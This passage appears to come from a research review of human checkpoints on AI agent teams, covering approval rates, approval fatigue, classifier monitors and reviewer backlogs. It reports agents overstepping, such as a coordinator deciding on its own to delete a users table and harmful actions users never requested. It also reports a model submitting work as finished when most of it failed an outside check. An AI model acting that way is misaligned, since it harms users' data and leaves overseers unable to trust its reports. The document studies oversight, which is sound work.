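UpBench also couldn't have shown that the checkpoint did harm. Agents retried only failed jobs, so correct work couldn't get worse. Because the expert's verdict defined failure, the expert couldn't miss a failure or reject good work. This set *d* to 1 and *f* to 0 in the gate formula, which no ordinary reviewer can guarantee.

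Whether the gain is worth paying for depends on the value of the job. Yi and colleagues compare a method that costs *c*₁ and succeeds at a rate *s*₁ with a more expensive one that costs *c*₂ and succeeds at a rate *s*₂. The expensive one pays off for jobs worth more than

*V* = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*s*₂ − *s*₁).

With GPT-5's gain of 14 points, a job has to be worth about seven times the added cost of the review and retry to break even. If a nearly free blind retry would have produced half the gain, the job has to be worth about 14 times the cost of the review for the review alone to break even. The reviewed runs also took longer. Upwork makes its money from freelancers' work, so it has a financial interest in finding that agents need freelancers.

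### Working alongside the agent

A person can also work alongside the agent throughout instead of waiting at a checkpoint. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared workspace where one agent and one person can both act at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper and analysing tables of data. In 150 sessions, 99 real people worked with an agent running on GPT-4o. They preferred the joint result to a lone agent's for 86 percent of trips, 74 percent of analyses and 66 percent of related-work sections.

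These results are preferences, so they don't give a failure rate. The agent working alone received only the opening request, while the agent working with a person could learn what that person wanted during the task. A traveller who mentions halfway through that she hates early flights will prefer the plan that avoids them. The participants also used 21 to 32 percent of their actions to work directly on the task, so part of the joint result was their own work.

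In a separate test, simulated users had information that the agents didn't. For the trips, this included budget limits and special requests about accommodation, and the score depended on whether the plan met them. The agent working alone therefore lost points for missing requirements it hadn't been given.

Despite this advantage, working with a user didn't always improve the results. With GPT-4o, the average score of finished trip plans rose from 0.59 to 0.67, but the share of trips finished within 30 steps fell from 87 to 74 percent. If unfinished plans score zero, the overall average falls from 0.52 to 0.49. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives a rise from 0.57 to 0.64. Talking to a person uses up steps, and the agents often communicated badly. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 percent of the sessions with real people, although all of those sessions produced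 a result.

### Real people at two checkpoints

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most informative trial, although it used the very old GPT-3.5-turbo. A single agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and carried it out in a simulated environment. The 248 participants, recruited online, each did six tasks in one of four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve, correct or replace each action, a third could do both, and the fourth had to accept whatever the agent did. The participants had little private information to add because the tasks weren't their own.

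The table gives the percentage of correct results.

| Task | Agent's plan | No checkpoint | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Alarms | Correct | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Flights | Correct | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
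| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

None of the differences between the averages is statistically significant, but some tasks show clear effects in both directions.

In the currency task, the agent's plan put two trades into one step, but the software allowed only one action per step, so one trade never happened. Participants who could edit the plan only had to split the step with a button the tutorial had explained, but nearly nine in ten still got a wrong result. Among those who couldn't edit it, 80 to 89 percent said they trusted the plan to work. Trust in the flawed credit card plan was about as high but much more reasonable, because that plan led to the right result in 78 percent of runs without a checkpoint.

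In the alarm task, people made a correct plan worse. The plan started with the top rating of 5, and in the group that could change only the plan, editing lowered the average rating to 4.3. Success in that group was 20 points lower than without any checkpoint.

For the trip to Japan, the plan was also correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving each action helped people catch this mistake, which they couldn't have caught when approving the plan because it came later. Across the trial, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended with a wrong result.

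Checkpoints at both stages also increased participants' mental load, and participants who had both were paid for ten extra minutes in a study meant to last 30. People who reviewed a stage were less confident about it.

These participants earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, and a customer moving her own money would presumably check more carefully. A current model would also write fewer flawed plans, so a reviewer would have fewer errors to fix and more correct plans to damage. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how large the effects are today, though it still supports the conclusion that a checkpoint can make results worse.

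### When the help arrives

Two experiments from 2026 varied what triggers human involvement. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested agents that operate professional software, such as a code editor. The agents worked alone, with a person who could take over at any time, or with permission to ask for help. Takeover raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate on one level of tasks from 6.7 to 66.7 percent, which would match 1 and 10 successes out of 15 tasks. The person operated the software during a takeover, so some of that success was human work. Permission to ask for help added little because the agents rarely asked. Magentic-UI's agents also rarely asked, doing so in at most one task in ten, although they failed about half of their tasks.

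A simple rule can replace the agent's judgement about when to ask for help. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent crafting items had to ask a person for help after a set number of failures. It always made a wooden sword when the limit was five or lower. For a stone pickaxe, which takes more stages, success dropped sharply once the limit exceeded three, apparently because the agent got into situations it couldn't recover from. Lower limits took more of the person's time. Such a rule also misses silent failures, because the agent doesn't register them.

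More human involvement can lower performance. *HAS-Bench* (2026) switches three kinds of participation on and off: answering the agent's questions, giving feedback and taking control. On problems with several stakeholders, the task score was 55.4 percent with all three and 67.9 percent with feedback alone. An audit of the runs made worse by extra involvement found that people had intervened too early and given redundant or distracting input.

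### Separating the three effects

Each effect needs its own control condition, in which the agents get everything except the thing under test.

| Effect | Control condition | What a remaining gain would show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No person, but the request includes everything the person knew | The person did more than brief the agents |
| A caught error | The agents pause at the same points and get a standard instruction to check their work | The person's judgement of this particular work mattered |
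| Another attempt | The agents retry the same jobs with the same budget and no feedback | The feedback helped beyond the second chance |

Mozannar and colleagues did not run a control in which the agents receive the human-written plan at the start, under the same instructions not to copy the answer. Shao and colleagues did not run one in which an agent works alone but knows the traveller's budget.

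A control in which UpBench's agents retried the failed jobs without feedback would still rely on an expert to identify the failures. A control without the expert would have to retry every job, including the successful ones, and let software choose between the two versions of each.

People also catch errors more easily when something has visibly gone wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) therefore includes both silent failures of a coding agent, where people have to decide to look, and visible ones, where the need for judgement is explicit. A trial should also count what the reviewer wrongly stops. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports the share of harmful actions blocked alongside the share of required actions completed, because a system can block more harmful actions by blocking more actions of every kind. For actions, these shares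 are *d* and 1 − *f*.

Some apparent tests of human approval involve no human judgement. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), an approval gate stopped 100 percent of unapproved high-risk requests, but the researchers generated the approvals at random. The result shows that the software obeys the decision, but the paper states clearly that the experiment did not test whether a person would decide well.

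### The missing comparison across designs

A limited search found no experiment that runs a swarm, a hierarchy and a gated pipeline on the same tasks, each with and without a human checkpoint. The claim that checkpoints help one design more than another therefore appears untested. Gains from separate studies can't be compared to test it, because the studies differ in more than design. Magentic-UI's hierarchy gained up to 22 points and UpBench's single agents gained 11 to 14, but Magentic-UI's user had access to written solutions, and UpBench's agents did different jobs from Magentic-UI's.

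*pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes a pipeline for economic theory with nine gates and six scheduled human reviews. When a gate finds a serious problem, the run stops, and the researcher can send the work back, overrule the gate with a written reason, edit the work or end the run. This should prevent the endless planning that ruined McEntire's pipeline. But finding out whether the pipeline needs the researcher more than a swarm does would require giving a swarm the same reviews.

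The closest experiment, in *Agents that Matter* (2026), removes an agent instead of adding a person and compares results before and after in several topologies. Removing the agent that the paper's method ranked highest improved success in 83 percent of the combinations of benchmark and topology, by an average of 6.4 points. In the Minecraft crafting game, though, centralized and hybrid teams got steadily worse as they lost agents. The same change can help one team and hurt another, which is a good reason to test checkpoints in the same way.

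Such an experiment could use 200 small software jobs like the login service, each with hidden tests that decide success. All three designs would attempt every job with the same model and budget, once with a human reviewer and once without. Each run would pause after using a fifth of its budget, rather than after the agents write a plan, because a swarm may never write one. The reviewer would see the agents' request and their files so far, and have ten minutes to comment or stop the run. In the runs without a reviewer, the agents would pause at the same point and receive a standard instruction to check their work.

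The number of interest is a difference between two gains, for example

(hierarchy with review − hierarchy without) − (swarm with review − swarm without).

If success rates are near 50 percent and the runs are independent, 200 runs per condition would detect a difference of 20 points about four times out of five. Detecting a difference of ten points would take about 800 runs per condition. The smaller version needs 1,200 runs in total, far fewer than the 29,000 in Zhou and colleagues' study of lost messages. It also needs 600 reviews, which would take 100 hours.

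Any of the three designs could plausibly gain the most from a human checkpoint. In a hierarchy, the reviewer could correct the coordinator, which no worker can do. In a swarm, she could settle the field names before the agents build incompatible parts. In a pipeline, the gates may already catch the errors she would catch, but she could also end a deadlock between gates.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how good their interventions are, how much time and mental effort they spend, and whether the work recovers. Those measurements would matter because a reviewer can check more of the work in ten minutes in some designs than in others. The reviewer of a hierarchy might read a single plan, while the reviewer of a swarm might have to read half-finished files from eight agents. If the swarm gained less from review than the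 hierarchy did, the experimenters would need to know whether the swarm's reviewer had found the problem and failed to fix it, or had never reached the right file.

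## Human review in deployed systems

Many companies require people to approve what their agents do, but these people often check very little. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Anthropic had a clearly dangerous request planted in a test, only 14 percent of testers refused it. Data from deployed systems show how people behave at checkpoints, but not how much the checkpoints help, because companies don't choose at random which work to review. Most of the data also don't separate single agents from teams.

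### How common checkpoints are

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps, 68 percent said their system runs at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47 percent said fewer than five. (The body of the paper gives the 68 percent as "fewer than 10".)

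Some of these interventions may not be checkpoints. An assistant that takes four steps, answers an employee's question and waits for the next one might count as an intervention, although nobody approved anything. In one of the clearer cases from the interviews, an agent recommends repairs to live systems and engineers decide whether to carry them out. Sixteen of the 20 teams fix the order of tasks in advance, so their systems are closer to pipelines than to swarms.

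The paper's abstract also states that 74 percent of systems "depend primarily on human evaluation". Only 31 people answered the question on evaluation methods, so the figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. They could choose several methods, and 52 percent chose an LLM judge, so the answers don't establish which method was primary. Human evaluation here also includes experts checking test answers during development.

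Pan and colleagues advise against reading their numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The numbers also can't show that short runs made these systems reliable enough to deploy, because the sample of 86 doesn't include projects that had the same limits but never reached a pilot.

Executives report even stricter rules. *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, by Boileau, De Pommerol and colleagues, describes a 2026 survey of 130 chief information and technology officers by the consultancy Oliver Wyman. Seventy percent of the chief information officers required human approval at each step. Only 10 percent could describe the core governance information for every agent in production, so many of the others may not know whether anyone follows the approval rule. The article doesn't define a step, which could be a single command or a whole stage of a project. Oliver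 Wyman also advises companies on these matters.

Claude Code usage shows how far practice can drift from a rule of approving everything. In the August report, Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These users aren't the executives' employees, but people under an approval rule have the same reasons to avoid the prompts.

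### Approving less and interrupting more

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people change the way they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces its main findings. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, this rose to more than 40 percent among users with 750 or more sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5 to about 9 percent, according to the same summary.

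The two trends are consistent, because users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, but once they let the agent run, they have to interrupt it. The figures therefore show a change in how users supervise the agent, but they don't show whether experienced users catch more mistakes. Experienced users are also the people who kept using the product, and anyone who had to stop the agent constantly may have given up long before session 750.

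An interruption isn't a human checkpoint as defined here, because the run doesn't wait for anyone. It works only if the user is watching, which is easy during a typical stretch of work, which lasted about 45 seconds, but much harder during the longest ones. The 99.9th percentile length grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Many users also no longer face the choice the study describes. Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Since August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier model decides whether to allow an action.

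### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a feature launched in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission requests. It warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97 percent figure from August is more recent.

A high approval rate could mean that the agent rarely asks for anything bad, or that the reviewer isn't looking. In the gate formula's terms, if a share *p* of requests is good, the reviewer approves a share

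*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

Very different situations give the same 97 percent.

| Out of 1,000 requests | Bad requests | Refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer (*d* = 1, *f* = 0) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Inattentive reviewer (*d* = 0.15, *f* = 0) | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| Reviewer who refuses only good requests (*d* = 0, *f* = 0.03) | 1 | 30 | 1 |

The second row is an extreme case, since an agent that made 200 bad requests in 1,000 would be unusually poor, but the approval rate alone can't rule it out. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved, users may have become less attentive, or those who refused most often may have switched to another mode.

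Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that many users read what they approve when the decision seems worth their time, which is some evidence for placing a checkpoint at the plan. However, a high rejection rate doesn't establish that reviewers are catching errors. A user may reject a sound plan because she has thought of something else she wants, and in the Plan-Then-Execute trial, people who edited a correct plan often made it worse.

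### A planted dangerous command

Measuring *d* requires showing reviewers requests already known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. It missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

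Testers refused about 17 percent of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But the report doesn't make clear whether the commands were planted at random times. If they weren't, the refusal rate may have dropped because people who click quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

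The testers were working on someone else's code and had nothing at stake, so an engineer protecting her own database would probably do better. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make the classifier the default. It reports no *f* for the testers.

The classifier did a little worse on real mistakes. In the earlier account, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed nine (17 percent). It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, so *d* is 0.83 and *f* is 0.004. But the 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The test leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss more of those.

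Anthropic says the classifier can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The testers' result is consistent with this because it shows how people responded to a stream of routine requests, not what a careful reviewer can do.

Hierarchies create another problem for human and automatic reviewers. Suppose the coordinator in the login job decides on its own to replace the table of users and orders a worker to delete the old one. In the worker's record, the deletion looks like what its user asked for. Anthropic's classifier therefore also checks each assignment when one agent delegates to another, because it can still compare the assignment with the person's request at that point. A human reviewer who sees only the worker's request to delete the table would likewise need the customer's original message.

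Auto mode still brings in a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The person then sees a few cases where something has gone wrong, instead of hundreds of routine requests. This should reduce fatigue, but it doesn't catch dangerous actions that the classifier allows.

### Forty changes and four hours

Even an attentive reviewer can run out of time. Suppose a team of agents finishes 40 changes to a company's software each day and a careful review of each takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take ten hours. If the company has one reviewer with four hours a day for this work, she can review 16 changes, leaving 24 unreviewed.

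If every change has to wait for her review, the queue grows by 24 changes a day. After a five-day week, it holds 120, which would take her seven and a half days to clear even if the agents stopped. If she also sends back a fifth of what she reads, and each revision takes another 15 minutes to review, each accepted change takes 1.25 reviews on average, and she clears fewer than 13 changes a day.

If the company won't let the queue grow, she can review 16 changes carefully or spend six minutes on each of the 40. Suppose a careful review catches a bad change 80 percent of the time. If she picks the 16 at random, she catches 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent, of all bad changes. Six-minute reviews are better only if they catch more than that. If she instead picks the 16 that look riskiest, and they include three quarters of the bad changes, she catches 60 percent in the same four hours.

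Doubling the number of agents could halve the share of bad changes the reviewer catches. If she checked a random 16 of 80 changes a day, she would see only a fifth of the bad ones and catch 16 percent of all bad changes.

The design of the agent team affects how much a human reviewer has to read. In a hierarchy, 40 changes might come from four plans, which the reviewer could review in an hour, but a swarm may have no plan to review.

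### A company whose reviewers fell behind

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that ran into this problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.) The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of new pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost none to about 90 percent.

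The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
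| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent while the total roughly tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. The number that received a written comment also rose, by about two thirds. People were reviewing more than before, but their reviews covered a smaller share of the total.

An approval without comment, like a click on a permission request, does not show how carefully the person checked. The typical reviewer silently approved about twice as many pull requests a month as before but still commented on only about three, which suggests that people handled the extra work by looking less closely.

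He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost reviews had rarely caught serious errors, or automated reviewers caught those errors instead. The measures are also coarse. If nobody notices that the login page lacks its lockout rule, nobody will undo the change, and it will count as a success.

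AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of review, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra corrections.

In open-source software, the rate of human review depends on the contributor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30 percent.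 Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI use, so agents can't fully explain why it is low.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests that month. A company can require reviews and assign reviewers, while an open-source project often depends on volunteers.

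### Help on long research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, during the previous six months, the company's researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. A classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome.

This doesn't mean that over half of the successes would have failed without help. If researchers stepped in on 60 percent of all tasks out of habit and it made no difference, 60 percent of the successes would include an intervention. Comparing this with the intervention rate among failed tasks would help a little. But people often step in because a task is going badly, so even useful interventions could be more common among the failures.

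OpenAI returned to the question in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents therefore didn't complete about 65 percent of the longer tasks on their own. Some of those tasks succeeded with a person's help, so this figure isn't the overall failure rate.

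The mix of tasks researchers chose to delegate changed, which may explain part of the improvement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. An equal mix of the two would give a success rate of 52 percent. If four in five tasks were training-run checks, the same agents would succeed 68 percent of the time.

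By October, agents were running for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays). Nobody can watch all of that, so researchers must be choosing when to look or waiting for a sign of trouble.

### Why reviewed work can fail more often

People tend to put checkpoints on work that could go badly wrong. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets agents work on his own code without approving each action. When a task touches other teams, such as reviewing a colleague's pull request, he goes back to checking each action. His supervised tasks could therefore cause more trouble than his unsupervised ones even if his checking helps.

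Suppose a company has 100 risky jobs and 100 routine ones, and review halves the failure rate of both.

| Type of job | Failure rate without review | Failure rate with review | Jobs reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 30% | 15% | 90 of 100 |
| Routine | 5% | 2.5% | 10 of 100 |

The 100 reviewed jobs have about 14 failures, and the 100 unreviewed jobs have between 7 and 8. Someone who compared only those totals would conclude that review nearly doubles the failure rate.

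The same problem affects one of Anthropic's comparisons. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and if many of them act like Kai, the manual sessions included more dangerous work to begin with. The experiment with planted commands avoids this problem because the testers and the classifier judged the same requests.

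Selection can also make review look more effective than it is. A careful team may both require checkpoints and write clearer requests, and the clearer requests, rather than the checkpoints, may prevent the failures.

Companies could avoid the problem by choosing some of the work to review at random. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, teams with an LLM judge sent its lowest-confidence decisions to experts and also had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. That sample lets them estimate how often the high-confidence decisions are wrong. To measure the effect of review, a company could review every risky job and a random tenth of the routine jobs, then compare that tenth with the other routine jobs. The result would apply only to routine work, because there would be no unreviewed risky jobs to compare.

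## Why the failure rates cannot be put side by side

The revised chart from Cemri and colleagues shows failure rates from 41.0 to 86.7 percent for multi-agent systems on benchmark tasks. These rates vary at least partly because most of the frameworks did different tasks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite this work at the start of their forecasting paper when they state that multi-agent systems fail "in production" 41 to 87 percent of the time, although the rates were not measured in production.

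Even an accurately quoted failure rate depends on how the experimenters scored the work, what budgets they set and which runs they counted, so the same behaviour can produce very different rates.

### One set of scores, several failure rates

Suppose system A scores 18 of 28 rubric points on every run. System B scores all 28 points on half its runs and 8 points on the other half, so it also averages 18.

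| What counts as failure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Each missing point | 36% | 36% |
| Any run without full marks | 100% | 50% |
| Any run below a pass mark of 60% | 0% | 50% |

The two systems are equal by the first rule, B is better by the second, and A is better by the third. A customer who can recognise a perfect result and run the system again would prefer B, while one who needs something usable every time would prefer A.

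A small change to the pass mark can also change the failure rate greatly. Because 18 out of 28 points is 64.3 percent, raising the pass mark from 64 to 65 percent raises A's failure rate from 0 to 100 percent. Experimenters who set the pass mark after seeing the scores can therefore choose which failure rate to report.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds 97 percent of the time, but all three succeed only 34 percent of the time. The same agent has a failure rate of 3, 30 or 66 percent, depending on the measure. Jarmak advises choosing the measure whose definition of failure best matches the real use. For the login service, the 3 percent rate would be relevant if tests could pick out a working version from the three. The 66 percent rate would be relevant if three customers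 each received one version and all three versions had to work.

### How many runs a rate needs

A failure rate from a small number of runs is only a rough estimate. If *x* of *n* independent runs fail and *p* = *x*/*n*, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

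Some accounts of McEntire's experiment suggest that his single agent succeeded in 28 separate runs. Even if it did, it might still fail about one time in eight, because the interval for no failures in 28 runs is 0 to 12 percent. ChatDev's revised rate probably comes from 20 failures in 30 runs, which gives an interval of 49 to 81 percent. MetaGPT's rate probably comes from 18 failures in 30, which gives 42 to 75 percent. These last two intervals overlap so much that the rates can't show which of the two frameworks is more reliable.

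A single run cannot establish a failure rate. A system that fails its only run might fail every time or one time in twenty.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually aren't. Agha and Miqdad's sequence for writing unit tests failed 7 of 90 runs, which gives an interval of 4 to 15 percent, but those runs were three attempts at each of 30 puzzles. If attempts at the same puzzle have a correlation of 0.5, three of them count as 1.5 independent attempts under the earlier formula for correlated estimates. The 90 runs then count as 45, and the interval widens to about 3 to 19 percent.

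Experimenters can measure the difference between two designs more precisely, without adding tasks, by comparing their results task by task. Tran and Kiela gave the same 1,175 questions to a single agent and a sequential team, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single agent got 33.1 percent right and the team 28.7 percent, a gap of 4.4 points. If those rates came from different sets of questions, the gap would be uncertain by 3.7 points either way. But the two systems were both right on 265 questions and both wrong on 714, so the gap comes entirely from the other 196, of which the single agent got 124 right and the team 72. Taking this overlap into account reduces the uncertainty to about 2.3 points either way.

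Small differences still take a lot of data to confirm. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five designs on 100 questions, then calculated how many questions they would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting each gap they saw, after correcting for making ten comparisons. Separating the consensus-based design from each of the other four would take 387 to 483 questions. Five of the remaining comparisons would take 1,120 to 2,514. The last one, between independent agents and an orchestrator with specialists, would take more than a million because their scores were almost identical. These estimates assume the true gaps are as large as the observed ones, which is optimistic for the largest gaps because luck probably contributed to them.

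### Teams that use more computing

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published comparisons to see whether teams of agents did better because they worked together or because they made more attempts. One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, shows how much the baseline matters. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the failure rate was 33.0 percent for a single run, 28.5 percent for a debate among five agents, and 25.3 percent for a simple vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate. Debate seems to help when compared with a single run, but it did worse than the vote and used more computation.

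Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for such comparisons. If a baseline does at least as well as the team without using more computing, the team has no advantage at that level of computing. A team can be credited with an advantage only over a baseline that used at least as much computing. By this rule, Anthropic's 90.2 percent gain doesn't establish an advantage for teamwork, because the team probably used several times as many tokens as the single agent.

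Working out an equal budget takes some care, because agents in a debate also read one another's answers. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads only the previous round's answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent samples from one agent, where *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes itself. Five agents and three rounds give 15 + 40*r*. In an experiment with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that such a debate used as many tokens as about 22 samples. A baseline with five samples, one for each agent, would have had less than a quarter of the debate's budget.

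In that experiment, the debate got 56.7 percent of 250 difficult multiple-choice questions right. A vote among 16 samples got 58.1 percent right and used 29 percent fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. But the debate ended with all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4 percent of the questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five agents that never communicated. A person who treats agreement as a sign that an answer is right would therefore miss more of the debate's errors.

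Five of the nine published studies compared teams with a single run and with a stronger baseline of several independent samples. Teams beat the single run in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did no better than the independent samples. Most of those 53 wins over the single run were small enough to be noise.

When researchers limited some resource equally for teams and single agents, teams did 1.2 percentage points worse on average. That average comes from only two studies, with 96 comparisons from Tran and Kiela and 18 from Kim and colleagues. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also points out that six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages can't show how often teams help in general.

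Tran and Kiela set equal limits on "thinking tokens", the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested three model families on questions that require several facts. The table gives the average failure rates.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.0% | 63.6% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| 10,000 | 57.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

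With a limit of 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason, and the teams did better than the single agent. The single agent led at 1,000 tokens and was almost level with the debate team at 10,000. It also used less of its token allowance, so its results count against the teams under the rule above. The sequential team did better than the single agent when the researchers masked 70 percent of the context or replaced that share with random words. None of the agents had tools, so these results are weak evidence about long jobs such as building software.

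Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, asked whether the agents in a team need to be separate. They had one agent play every role in workflows designed for several agents, taking the roles in turn in a single conversation. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite this work as evidence that "simpler" single agents often match teams, but the single agent in Xu's study followed the team's workflow, which is not especially simple.

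On six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, now an old model, the single agent's scores ranged from 3.7 points below the team's to 1.0 point above on one set of workflows. On another set, which Xu and colleagues had designed to suit a single agent, it scored up to 0.7 points higher than the team. Separate agents therefore added little, except perhaps on questions that need several documents, where the single agent scored 3.7 points lower.

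The cost savings are less certain. A model can reuse its processing of earlier text within one conversation, but Xu and colleagues could only estimate the saving for GPT-4o mini. When they measured it with the open model Qwen-3 8B, the single agent took 53.5 seconds per task on one workflow, compared with 55.0 for the team, and was slightly slower than the team on the other. They didn't give the single agent and the team equal budgets, so their experiment tests whether separate contexts help a given workflow. It doesn't show what a single agent could do with the team's budget.

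Sometimes the resource to equalise is information. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, each of five agents received only some of the facts, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong answer. The debate failed 81.8 percent of the time and used 23,604 tokens, while a single agent with all the facts failed 7.5 percent of the time and used 777. Guessing among the four options would have failed 75 percent of the time. A vote among agents with the same partial information and almost the same number of tokens as the debate failed 99.0 percent of the time. The debate's lead over the vote is poor evidence that the agents understood one another, because the debate failed less often (75.2 percent) when each agent received messages about unrelated questions.

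Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave every design the same information but deliberately let the total number of tokens vary. It ranged from about 15,000 per question for the consensus-based design and the independent agents to 55,000 for the sequential pipeline, which had the best score. The pipeline's small lead may therefore be due to the extra tokens it used.

### Who or what decides that a run failed

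The agent itself is the least reliable scorer. In a test Jarmak reports, one model submitted finished work in every trial, but an outside check found that only 44 percent of its submissions solved the task. The model's failure rate is 0 percent if a submission counts as success and 56 percent if the work has to pass the check.

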